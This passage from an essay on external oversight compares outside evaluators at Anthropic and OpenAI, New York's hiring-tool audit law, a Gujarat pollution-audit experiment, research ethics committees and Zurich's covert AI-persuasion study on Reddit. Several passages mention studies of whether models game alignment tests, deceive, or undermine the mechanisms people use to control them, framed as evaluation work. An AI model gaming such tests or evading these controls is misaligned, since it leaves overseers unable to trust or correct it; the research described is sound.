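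This reason may be sincere, and anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may even find it a good one. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. On 4 December Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's findings, so it was not hiding evidence to dispute them. Still, the committee had to trust METR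 much as it would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic.

How much this matters depends on how much judgement the evaluators had to use. An accountant's signature on a company's accounts is informative even to people who never see the receipts, because the accountant applies detailed standards that other accountants know. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nothing similar exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. If a model does well on an alignment test, they cannot easily tell whether training has improved the model or taught it to game the test. Cotra thinks outside evaluators can do useful work, but that the science does not yet justify calling it "auditing", and that researchers cannot develop standards if the evidence stays private.

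METR's account supports her. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it, so another competent team might well have reached a different figure. Anthropic could answer part of the objection without publishing anything by letting a second evaluator examine the same evidence in confidence and say whether it agreed. However, two teams with similar backgrounds might make the same mistakes, and a confidential review would not give other researchers the material they need to develop standards.

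### Doubts about METR's independence

Some critics doubted that METR could do the job. In September, before Anthropic had announced the details of the access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because it had too few staff and was too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also housed some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

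The autumn's reviews are only partial evidence on this question. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, so its ties did not keep it from publishing an unwelcome finding. It is unclear whether evaluators without such ties would have been harsher or asked about something else. The field is small, and a rule excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might exclude many of the people who understand the models. Disclosing ties and adding a second team seem more practical than a ban.

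Gyges's stronger objection was that METR has no power over Anthropic that the company could not take away. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners if it dislikes their report. Anthropic entered its agreement voluntarily. Ending it would probably bring bad publicity, which is a real constraint on a company that advertises its commitment to safety, but a weaker one than a legal duty.

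### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge on 12 September by promising that his company would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published the terms on which it wanted to work with assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had chosen four areas for them to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor published them. This is common practice in computer security, where an early announcement can help attackers. The delay makes less sense when an assessor finds that the company's safety tests are poor, since users would benefit from knowing that at once.

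OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The protocols cover the scope of each assessment, disputes, conflicts of interest and delays before publication.

Apollo Research's team of six has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the mechanisms people use to align and control them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes four lines of inquiry: whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

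Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in more detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that is unreleased. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering), selected evaluations, transcripts from training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce acknowledges that this is not comparable to employee-like access.

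OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant the team's requests to see more. This gives OpenAI considerable control over what the assessors can discover, much as AstraZeneca's managers helped choose the projects that auditors examined in depth. Transluce will partly remedy this by reporting what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. AstraZeneca's auditors had no public report in which to do this.

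The most important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It otherwise controls the text of its report, subject to OpenAI's right to request redactions. If the team found that a released model rarely deceives people but a more capable internal model often does, the public report could include only the reassuring finding. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version, so somebody outside the management will see both findings.

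| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | Internal tests of alignment |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| Redaction | Narrow categories in the October terms, any non-public information in the November assessment | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request |
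| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Comment on the limits | METR can disclose redactions and say whether they were justified | Transluce can report refused requests and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers were disappointed with the programme, which they thought fell far short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Altman said at a conference that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act when nobody was forcing it to. But he pointed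 out that the company presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He hoped the pilots would be a step towards it.

Transluce expects a follow-up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, although it and OpenAI have not settled the details. A short pilot is a sensible start if OpenAI does expand it. Narrow access can also be adequate for a narrow question, and Apollo's four questions are specific enough that its report could answer them fairly clearly. But narrow access will not reveal a danger that neither OpenAI nor the assessors thought to include.

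### Who could stop a release

None of these organisations has announced that it can stop a release. If METR concluded that a new Anthropic model was too dangerous, it could publish that view, but Anthropic could still release the model.

One can defend this on grounds of candour, as Digital Catapult did when its ethics committee declined to rule on start-ups. Evaluators also lack democratic authority to make such a decision, and making it would be a heavy responsibility. But in Dessein's model, a veto can be worthwhile when the conflict of interest is extreme, and a plausible example is a company that could earn billions from an AI model it has reason to think dangerous.

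Another option is to give the evaluators no veto but send their findings to somebody who has one. OpenAI's arrangement comes closer to this than Anthropic's. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full report. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. However, the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a legislature that wanted a more independent decision would have to give a regulator the power to delay releases.

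The new agreements also do little to help the fairness workers whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. METR, Apollo and Transluce look mainly for deception, loss of control and the acceleration of AI research. Developers still rely mostly on their own staff to notice when a product treats one group of customers worse than another, and those staff will have to persuade a product team to take the problem seriously.

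## New York City's hiring law: employers decide whether it applies to them

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let outside evaluators in, and either company could end the arrangement. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring and promotion tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the United States. The city decides what the audit measures, but each employer judges whether the law covers its tool and picks the auditor.

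### What an employer has to do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". According to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, such a tool must use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and the employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace" its own discretion. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the law excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters as long as they do not steer decisions about people.

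Suppose a bank in Manhattan ranks job applicants with a tool that the law covers. The tool must have had a bias audit within the past year, and the bank must post a summary of the latest audit on its website. Ten business days before using the tool, the bank must tell candidates in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, although the city's rules do not require the bank to provide one. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

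The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites complaints about employers that skipped the audit, did not post the summary or did not give the notices. The law does not forbid bad results, so the department does not invite complaints about them there.

| Decision | What the city fixes | What it leaves open |
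|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The definition of a covered tool | Employers judge whether they use their tools in a way that meets it |
| Auditor | The auditor must be independent | Employers choose the auditor and agree the fee |
| Measurement | Impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity | Auditors decide how to examine the tool and what evidence to collect |
| Publication | A yearly summary on a website | Employers decide how much to explain |
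| Response to a bad result | Nothing | Employers decide whether to change the tool |

Auditors do not count as independent if they helped build the tool or work for the employer, but being paid by the employer to do the audit does not disqualify them.

### The impact ratio

An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often.

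If the bank's tool selects 60 of 200 applicants in one group and 36 of 200 in another, the selection rates are 30% and 18%, and the second group's impact ratio is 18/30, or 0.60. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 0.8, the bank would have to select 48 people from the second group. But Local Law 144 sets no passing score and requires only that the bank publish the ratio, so the bank could publish 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. It might still be breaking other laws against discrimination, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite the published figure. That risk puts some pressure on the bank to improve the tool, but also gives it a reason to look for a more flattering figure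 or to conclude that the law does not apply.

The city's choice of the impact ratio settled a question about fairness that Morley and colleagues would leave to a company's staff. The ratio ignores qualifications. The hiring tool in the earlier example gave qualified men and women the same chance, but its impact ratio would be 0.75 because it selected 20% of men and 15% of women overall. The city's choice is reasonable for a public measure, since an employer's own records of who is qualified may be biased. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate a tool but does not prove that the tool is unfair.

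The calculation is simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to do it. They list data reliability among the problems that still need attention.

The choice of data can greatly change an audit's result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on AI auditing, points out that the law allows an audit to leave out certain past data, such as data from a particular period, if the public is told. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups applied to the bank in each half of the year. The tool selected 30 from one group and 10 from the other in the first half, then 30 and 26 in the second. The ratio for the whole year is 0.60, but for the second half alone it is 0.87. Using only the second half could be honest, for instance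 if the vendor had fixed a fault in July. Readers of the summary would know that the first half was missing, but not how including it would have changed the ratio.

Ratios are also unstable when there are few applicants. If a tool selects 6 of 20 people in one group and 4 of 20 in another, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more person from the second group raises it to 0.83.

### Deciding whether the law applies

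DCWP's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. According to DLA Piper, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on a draft of the rules by the research institute Data & Society, objected that the draft defined the tools too narrowly.

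Suppose the bank weights the tool's score at 40% and the interview and CV at 30% each. The law covers the tool because its score has the largest weight. If the bank weights all three equally, the law no longer applies, even though the score may still determine who gets many of the jobs.

Many recruiters do not use explicit weights. A recruiter might look at a ranked list, read some CVs and believe that the ranking was only one consideration, yet rarely call anyone from the bottom half. The bank's lawyers could then conclude that the law does not cover the tool, and the bank would not have to tell anyone. Morgan Lewis' *New York City issues final rule on AI bias law* (2023) advised employers to identify the tools they use, determine whether the law covers them, and consider an audit only if it does.

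*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices about their use of the tools.

The other 373 employers may not all have been required to post audits. Some may have used no automated tool, or given its output too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have ignored the law. Someone searching an employer's website and finding no audit cannot tell whether the employer has complied, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". If the law covered a tenth of the 373, about 37 were in breach, and if it covered half, about 187 were.

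Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, which is also hard to interpret. The tools may have selected people at similar rates, or employers with worse ratios may have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not cover them.

The city could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring all employers above a certain size to declare which hiring software they use and why they consider any of it exempt. An employer that declared nothing would be in breach, and DCWP would have a list of employers to choose inspections from. AstraZeneca's auditors also lacked such a list. Some declarations would contain mistakes, and small employers might find the work a nuisance, but a declaration should cost much less than an audit.

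From October 2027, Connecticut will instead require employers to disclose their use of a tool if its output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This seems to cover the bank that weights three criteria equally. But Connecticut will not require bias audits, so applicants may learn about more tools but less about how each one treats different groups.

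### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement over the two years from July 2023. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested its complaint system and repeated one of its reviews of employers.

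DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received only two about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. Other complaints may never have reached the agency. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public information line, 75% of the calls never got through to DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Fixing the phone line would solve only part of the problem, because candidates mostly learn about a hiring tool from the notice, so an employer that sends no notice also makes a complaint less likely.

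DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. DLA Piper adds that DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

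Some of the 17 may not be violations, and several may belong to one company. All 32 companies had published an audit, since DCWP took their names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows that DCWP missed problems in the audits it read, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit. To find such employers, the Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that make or use hiring tools.

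DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records and more technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. These were probably the most useful recommendations, because DCWP hardly looked for violations and so had little basis for believing that they were uncommon.

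The department has since become more assertive. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner after Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) told companies to reassess how they comply with the city's rules. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November DCWP had a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and names algorithmic decision-making as one of its early priorities. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound threatening, but the extra staff and money are real.

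A May 2026 bill would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight within DCWP. Hoodline reports that the office would run a complaints portal and recommend enforcement action. This could make complaints easier to file, but employers would still be the first to decide whether the law covers them.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An employer that accepts the law applies to it can still look for a lenient auditor. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the official page for the rules, includes a public comment arguing that the city should regulate auditors too. Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are hired and paid matters a great deal.

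In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. The study included 473 plants around two cities, and the researchers chose about half of them at random for the new system, which had four parts:

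- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings.

Under the old system, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but repeat checks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

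Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives and not just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28% cut in emissions. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

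The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But random assignment may have been necessary for the other changes to work, since a plant that can choose its auditor can still favour a lenient one. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL.

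### From factories to hiring tools

New York could copy the first two parts of the system fairly easily. Employers would pay a fee into a central pool, and DCWP would assign them auditors from an approved list. This would remove an auditor's incentive to please the client, but DCWP would have to set the fee high enough to pay for proper work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to learn how a client works, as they may with complicated hiring systems.

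Gujarat's repeat checks would be harder to copy in AI auditing. The checkers in Gujarat took their own samples from the same chimneys and waste pipes, but an AI auditor often calculates ratios from records supplied by the employer or vendor. A second auditor with the same records would get the same ratios, even if the employer had left out half the applicants. For a repeat check to be useful, the second auditor would need access to the original applications or would have to run the tool on new test cases.

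Two competent AI auditors might disagree about which applicants would make fair test cases, whereas the pollution checkers could measure the particulates in a chimney by an agreed method. DCWP could settle this by prescribing a standard set of test cases for each kind of job, but vendors might then tune their tools to it.

Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once. In New York, an employer that honestly reports an impact ratio of 0.60 faces no penalty under Local Law 144. More independent auditors would give applicants and journalists better figures, but employers might not improve their tools unless lawsuits or bad publicity followed.

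The new audit system also failed to get more plants to submit audits. Under either system, around 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close a plant for this. Some had shut down or were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audits. Plants that did not submit one usually claimed that the requirement did not apply to them. New York employers can make the same judgement without having to state it. Assigning auditors at random could therefore improve audits like the 18 that the students found, but it would not reveal how many of the other 373 employers should have had one.

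## Research ethics committees: local boards, single boards and China's two-level review

Medical researchers need an independent ethics committee to approve their plan before they can start a clinical study, whereas a New York employer chooses its own auditor and can keep using a hiring tool whatever the audit finds. Morley and colleagues cite research and medical ethics as fields that already balance strictness with flexibility. If they are right, people designing boards for AI could copy an arrangement that has existed for decades. Research ethics committees are also easier to test than AI ethics boards, because researchers can send the same study to many committees and compare their decisions.

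### How a committee works

England has 67 committees for research in the National Health Service and some related fields, coordinated by a central body, the Health Research Authority. Trace and Kolstoe explain how they work in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (2017). Each committee has up to 18 members, a mix of medical or research professionals and lay people. It meets once a month and considers about six studies in four hours, or roughly 40 minutes each. Members can question the researchers before giving an opinion. A study can go ahead if the opinion is favourable and is refused if it is unfavourable. Most often the opinion is provisional, and the researchers have to make changes or answer questions first.

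The Health Research Authority gives every committee the same ten headings to work through, such as the balance of risks and benefits, the choice of participants, and the information people receive before they consent. The procedure is strict in that researchers cannot skip the review. But the headings do not specify how much risk is acceptable, and members have wide discretion in interpreting them.

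Research ethics review is a counterexample to the link Morley and colleagues draw between outside responsibility and strictness. Independent people make the decision and can stop the study, but the requirements they apply are mostly flexible.

### Twelve committees and one trial

In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) tested whether UK committees would agree about a trial the researchers were planning. Premature babies often need blood transfusions, and doctors disagree about whether to keep feeding them milk during one. Some stop the feeds for about 12 hours because they fear that feeding could bring on a serious gut disease, which affects about 1 in 20 very premature babies and kills about a third of those who get it. Others think stopping is more dangerous. The trial would randomly assign about 4,500 babies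 to one practice or the other.

With the Health Research Authority's help, the researchers sent the same application to 12 committees. The committees had agreed to take part in such an exercise, but their members did not know which application was part of it.

The main difficulty was consent. Parents would receive an explanation of the trial, and their baby would take part unless they objected. Nine committees raised concerns about this. The researchers defended it in writing and at meetings. Nine committees then approved the trial and three refused. All three considered this form of consent invalid. The median time from a committee's meeting to its final decision was 14 working days, and the longest was 33.

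Both sides had a reasonable case. The researchers argued that doctors already used both practices routinely without asking parents' permission. One of the committees that refused thought parents had to sign something, so that they personally understood what they were agreeing to. More facts about milk or transfusions would not have resolved the disagreement. A researcher in the UK normally applies to one committee, even for a trial in many hospitals, so the future of this trial would have depended on which committee received it.

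Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes of these meetings and of two exercises that the Health Research Authority ran itself. In those exercises, committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections and a study of boxes meant to make it safer for parents to sleep beside a newborn. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Study | Committees | Approved, or provisional | Refused | Chance that two of the committees disagree |
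|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding during transfusions | 12 | 9 | 3 | 41% |
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 | 6 | 51% |
| Sleep boxes | 20 | 15 | 5 | 39% |

The lower two rows probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the committees could not question the researchers, who might have resolved some of their concerns. For example, two thirds of the committees raised concerns about side effects or worsening infections in the herbal trial, although the researchers had tried to address safety in their documents. The first row is more realistic, but 61 of the 88 committees that the Health Research Authority invited declined to take part, and those that took part may not be typical.

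### Different reasons

The committees' reasons varied even more than their decisions. In the herbal trial, 15 committees raised 130 different themes, and only 24 of these came up in more than a third of the committees. Many concerned small changes to the information sheet. Trace and Kolstoe called a theme a "top theme" if more than half the committees discussed it, and gave each committee a score:

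consistency score = top themes the committee raised / all themes the committee raised.

The average was 0.23 for the herbal trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the feeding trial. Only one committee scored above 0.5 in any of the exercises.

A low score is not always a fault. A committee that raises 20 themes, five of them top themes, scores 0.25. If it also notices a dangerous flaw that every other committee missed, its score falls to 0.24. The measure does not distinguish a valuable objection from a member's dislike of a form's layout. Trace and Kolstoe accept that some inconsistency is probably inevitable and that nobody has established how much is acceptable.

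Still, a refusal is hard to defend if the researchers cannot learn the reason for it. The committees in the herbal trial fell short of accountability because the minutes did not make clear why six refused while nine gave a provisional opinion.

The feeding trial is easier to deal with because all the refusals concerned one issue that other trials will also raise, and Gale and colleagues asked for guidance on it. If the Health Research Authority decided once whether parents may opt out instead of opting in when a trial compares two standard treatments, it would remove most of this disagreement. Kaplow's argument for rules applies well to such a repeated question, but much less to the herbal trial's 106 themes that were each raised by at most a third of the committees, since no one could write a rule in advance for every doubt a member might have.

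Research ethics therefore combines strictness with flexibility, as Morley and colleagues claim, but the flexibility means that two teams with equally good studies can get different answers. An AI board with the same freedom would probably be at least as inconsistent, because it would have fewer past cases to learn from.

### Central and local committees in Europe

A country can also have each hospital's own committee review a study, or combine local and central review. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, compared these arrangements using a study of brain injuries at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. The brain injury study observed patients and collected scans and blood samples, but did not test a new treatment.

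No committee rejected the study, but countries classified it differently. Fourteen classed it as purely observational, France and Hungary as interventional, the Netherlands as observational with diagnostic interventions, and Serbia as both. The median time from submission to the last approval a hospital needed was 114 days, and times ranged from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at a centre in the UK.

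| Approval needed | Hospitals with known times | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Local committee only | 10 | 50 |
| One central committee for the whole country | 16 | 98 |
| Central committee, then a brief local check, mainly of feasibility | 15 | 104 |
| Central committee, then a full local review | 17 | 189 |

The slowest arrangement made hospitals repeat the central committee's work. Adding a central review to a local one may therefore fail to combine the advantages of both. A brief local check seems to have added little time, so a mixed arrangement need not be slow if each body has a different job.

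The advantage of purely local review is less certain than it looks. Only ten hospitals with purely local review had usable figures, and they were in different countries from the hospitals with central review, so the gap may come from national laws or the number of staff. Extra rounds of review were also more common after a central submission (73% of hospitals) than after a local one (20%). Timmers and colleagues measured the time review took but not its quality, and a committee that approves a study in a day may not have examined it carefully.

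Faster review does not necessarily mean less work in total. France's central committee covered seven hospitals at once, whereas each of the four Spanish hospitals needed its own approval. Local committees can work at the same time, which helps researchers start early but doesn't reduce the number of people reading the same documents.

### The American move to a single board

The United States has tried to end this duplication. A trial in 30 hospitals could once involve 30 committees, known there as institutional review boards, each reviewing the whole plan. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, which describes a web platform for coordinating reviews, summarises complaints that the boards repeated and contradicted one another and that their reviews used up grant money. Some research suggested that duplicate reviews made studies less likely to meet ethical standards, perhaps because each board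 asked for a change that made sense alone but not alongside the others.

Federal officials began revising the rules in July 2011. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, began requiring a single board for multi-site studies in 2018. In 2020 the Common Rule, the regulation that covers research on people across most federal agencies, extended the requirement to most other federally funded multi-site studies. One board now reviews each of these studies, and the other institutions sign agreements to rely on its decision.

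There is no proof that single-board review saves time. A 2023 assessment, *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, concluded that many of the expected benefits had not yet appeared. Researchers and administrators were frustrated, and many felt that the requirement had shifted their work elsewhere or added to it. Institutions lacked the systems to test whether studies were routinely starting sooner.

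Individual trials help to explain the frustration with single boards. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* reports that the first hospital's approval took 11 months under a reliance arrangement, but later hospitals took only about a month each, which it counts in the arrangement's favour. It also cites an average of two months for approval of industry studies at a group of research centres. At that rate, ten hospitals reviewing the trial at the same time would all have finished long before the single board approved the first one. A single board makes more sense for a trial that has many sites or keeps adding them, because the slow start happens only once.

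Paperwork between institutions caused much of the delay in another trial. *Recruiting underrepresented individuals in a double pandemic* describes how the University of Pittsburgh reviewed a study on behalf of other institutions. Some quickly handed over the review, while others insisted on doing their own detailed review first. One asked for a modification after handing over the review, which held up recruitment there for seven weeks. The whole trial started two months late. Pittsburgh eventually reduced errors by sending out forms with the standard answers already filled in.

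A larger study, *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues, 2023), compared 85 sites that could choose between local review and several kinds of reliance agreement. Approval took longest at sites that used SMART IRB, a standard agreement designed to make reliance easier. Sites in the Midwest finished the local stage 129 days sooner on average than those in the South. Because sites chose their own arrangements, those with slow administrations may have been more likely to pick SMART IRB. The study also took place while institutions were still learning the new system.

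Some evidence, however, favours central boards. The paper on the device trial cites earlier research by Abbott and colleagues, who found that boards acting for several institutions took only 20% of the time that local boards needed for industry-sponsored trials. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance During the Start-up*, a study of large heart trials, suggests that central boards may make starting a trial more efficient. But the sites in that study needed nearly nine months from first contact to first participant, and ethics review accounts for only part of that time.

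Experience may reduce the delays. Johnson, Singleton and colleagues (2022), in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, draw on more than 70 studies and over 800 reliance arrangements in one national network. They recommend separating the single board's duties from those each hospital keeps, and collecting local information in a standard form. This advice fits the European figures, in which a second review was a burden mainly when it repeated the first.

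### Local knowledge and consistency

A distant board may not know things about a site that a local board would. Suppose a trial recruits at a hospital where many patients read little English. The hospital's own board would probably ask about translated consent forms, but a board in another state might not think of it. US rules therefore expect each site to tell the single board about "local context". *Local context review by single institutional review boards* reports that the meaning of this term remains unclear. Earlier work had found five possible goals for local context review, including protecting local participants, obeying state law and checking whether the study was feasible.

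Until institutions agree on what local knowledge is for, nobody can properly measure how much of it single boards lose. A short list of questions for every site would be a sensible minimum, although it would only bring out the local facts that its writers had thought to ask about.

With a single board, every site in a study follows the same decision, but decisions can still vary from one study to the next. The 12 committees that split over the feeding trial belonged to a system that already used a single committee for each study. Single review also applies a mistaken refusal to every hospital, while under local review some hospitals could still go ahead.

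Some critics would rather change what committees ask for. *Beyond regulatory approaches to ethics* uses the case of a genetic test at the bedside to argue that centralised review has come to treat ethics as the documentation of informed consent, and that this can obstruct valuable research. It calls for researchers, committees and funders to develop the skill to make good moral decisions in context. The refusals of the feeding trial all concerned the form of consent, which gives this criticism some support. But even researchers with this skill would still want their own studies to go ahead.

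### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had a great deal of discretion, and their use of it caused a scandal. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they tested how well AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI models wrote replies, which the researchers checked for harmful content and then posted without telling anyone on the forum that AI had written them. In one version of the experiment, the model also received the original poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts.

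The university's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences had seen the project in advance. According to the university's account, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

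A university spokesperson told the *Washington Post* (Ho, 2025) that the committee's assessments were recommendations without legal force and that the researchers themselves were responsible for the project. The experiment broke Reddit's guidelines and went ahead without users' consent, according to *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025).

People may respond differently to an argument if they know that a machine wrote it, so the researchers could argue that a warning would have spoiled the experiment. But they could have asked the forum's moderators for permission, or recruited volunteers who knew that some of the replies they received over the following months might come from AI. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that people who take part in a study are providing a service and must be told of the risks, even low ones.

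The forum's moderators made the experiment public in late April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning. It is odd that the university defended the approval while also describing it as only a recommendation. The researchers had presented the study as approved by the committee, which a reader would naturally take to mean that the committee was satisfied with it.

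Reddit announced that it would make formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. Ho reported that the committee planned to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand. This should improve its advice, but the committee had already identified the right problems. Like Google's short-lived council, it had no power to make anyone solve them. Unless the university also makes the advice binding, the next team can decline it as the first one did, and participants will again have to rely on a scandal to get the rules enforced.

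### Stanford's review of risks to society

A panel at Stanford University has some of the power that the Zurich committee lacked, because it has control over grant money. Applicants to certain grant programmes, the first of which was a large one for AI, cannot receive funding until they complete an Ethics and Society Review. They describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and the panel, made up of academics from different fields, asks for improvements.

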